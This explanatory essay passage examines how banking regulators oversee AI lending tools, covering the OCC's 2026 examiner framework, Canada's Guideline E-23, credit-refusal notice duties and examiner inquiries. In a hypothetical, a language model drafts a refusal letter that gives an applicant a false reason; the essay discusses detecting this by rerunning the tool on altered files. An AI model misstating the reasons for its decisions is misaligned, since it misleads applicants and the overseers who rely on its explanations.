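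The loss is limited. Even for ordinary models, the April guidance sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of test cases, so banks would have had to choose those figures themselves anyway. It does give banks a common account of what validators should examine in these models and who should challenge them. A large bank can extend that account to language models without help. The gap is probably worse for a mid-sized bank, whose staff may have to argue with a much larger vendor without guidance to support them.

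In April the agencies also promised to issue, "in the near future", a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects comments and imposes no rules. It is unconfirmed whether they have since issued it. The FDIC has published a different request, which covers its examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

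### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, one of the three agencies, the OCC, partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's current term for AI. The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. It applies to OCC examiners, so it doesn't bind the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. The association of state bank supervisors had published its own AI framework in September, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

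The OCC (2026) suggests judging a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, more than by its technical sophistication. It says a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. This gives examiners a reason to look at some of the rule-based software that the April guidance leaves out.

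Examiners can sort AI uses into four tiers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples include real-time credit decisions in the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second-highest. If Maria's bank lets the tool reject applicants on its own, that use would be in the highest tier. Having an underwriter approve each draft would seem to move it down one tier.

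That gives the bank a reason to add an underwriter even if she doesn't have time to read the files. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the OCC anticipated that a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or stop an action, and that high volumes of approvals can undermine the oversight. An examiner could therefore ask how long the underwriter spends on each file and how often she disagrees with the draft.

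Parts of the framework come close to bounded reasoning. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that a bank may state a system's limits in testable terms, and may separate what the system can do alone from what needs review, abstention or escalation. Activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. If a bank approves a tool for personal loans and it correctly assesses a company that applied by mistake, an examiner could still treat this as a failure. The limit that should have stopped the tool didn't work, and the next company's accounts may be harder to read.

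Steptoe reports that the OCC also recognises that validating a system once may be insufficient when outputs vary or a vendor alters the model. The firm suggests that banks consider whether their contracts require notice of material changes. Greenberg Traurig adds that a bank generally stays accountable for a system that an outside company builds or hosts, even if the vendor's product is built on the model of another company with which the bank has no contract. A bank that can't inspect such a model would have to negotiate for access, test it from the outside or restrict what it does.

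The framework's wording is mostly permissive, and it lists many things a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC doesn't expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves, and it sets no compulsory scoring formula or fixed controls for each tier. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports only that some traditional model risk principles "may be instructive". Maria's bank now has a good idea of what an examiner might ask, but it still has to decide how many wrong refusals are too many.

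### Canada's Guideline E-23

Canada has kept AI inside its model risk rules. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises Canada's federally regulated banks and insurers, published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline has no equivalent of the $30 billion mark. It covers institutions of every size, and each is supposed to apply it in proportion to its size and risks.

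Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning methods. It also covers methods that rest on judgement, so a set of lending rules that underwriters drew up from experience might count too. At a Canadian bank, Maria's language model would be in scope, and the code around it might be as well. The bank would have to list the model in an inventory, rate its risk, have it independently reviewed and monitor it in use. For AI, the Superintendent's concerns include bias and how far the bank can explain the model's results.

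Including language models in the rules doesn't solve the validation problems. A Canadian bank can see no more of a vendor's training data than an American one can, and it won't learn what refused applicants would have done. But it has to assess those gaps under a known procedure and decide whether it can accept them. The American exclusion makes it easier for a bank to avoid that decision, at least until an examiner visits. E-23 is not yet in force, so we can't yet tell from experience which approach leads to better tools.

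### Reasons for refusing credit

The strictest requirement on Maria's bank comes from consumer law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation require a US lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered. It isn't enough to tell Maria that she didn't meet the bank's internal standards or that her score was too low.

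The model guidance is voluntary, but this duty is legally binding, and the OCC treats it as current. Legal 500 reports that the OCC's November framework rates a system's explainability partly by whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for these notices. The OCC also says that using AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations.

The duty is a practical test of auditable reasoning because it requires a true account of one decision, regardless of overall accuracy. Suppose the bank correctly refuses Maria under its policy, but the language model drafts a letter that falsely gives her short credit history as the reason. She might spend a year building up her credit history when she should have been paying off debt.

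A bank can avoid this where a fixed rule makes the decision. When the code calculates that Maria's payments are 44% of her countable income, it can attach the reason "debt payments too high for income", and the language model only has to word the letter. Even then, the record should show that the bank excluded the $600 and why, or Maria won't understand how a ratio she calculated as 38% became 44%.

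It is harder when the language model weighs the whole file and recommends refusal. Its written explanation may omit what influenced it, but the bank can check a stated reason by rerunning the tool on an altered file, just as it could test Maria's suspicion about her address. Suppose the reason given in the letter is the debt ratio. The bank could change a copy of the file so that the $600 comes from catering customers, which lowers the ratio to 38%. If the tool still recommends refusal in most of the runs, the ratio can't be the whole reason.

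An underwriter who reads the file and decides for herself can state her own reasons, but if she approves the model's draft after twenty seconds, the letter presents the model's account as the bank's reasons, and she can't say whether they are true. A record of how long she spent on the file would at least show which of these happened.

### What examiners have asked and published

Supervisors have started to examine how banks use these tools. *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report carried by CNA in June 2026, describes routine examinations in which the OCC and the Federal Reserve asked banks to map their use of AI in lending and other high-risk areas. The regulators also asked about vendors, human oversight and "kill switches" that can shut a system down. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej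 Times, 2026) reports that by October all three agencies were asking whether banks could track and audit AI agents' decisions.

Both reports rely on unnamed sources and describe the questions without giving the banks' answers. Neither contains an error rate, a referral rate or any other result for a tool that examiners have assessed. Federal rules keep examination findings on individual banks confidential, so a loan tool could do badly in an examination without applicants finding out.

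Banks could publish how often their tools refer applicants and how many of the tools' refusals a second underwriter overturns. Researchers who tested eight eye-screening systems in London published a similar measure, how often the systems sent healthy eyes to a human grader. Banks have little commercial reason to do the same, since the figures would interest competitors and might help people who submit forged statements.
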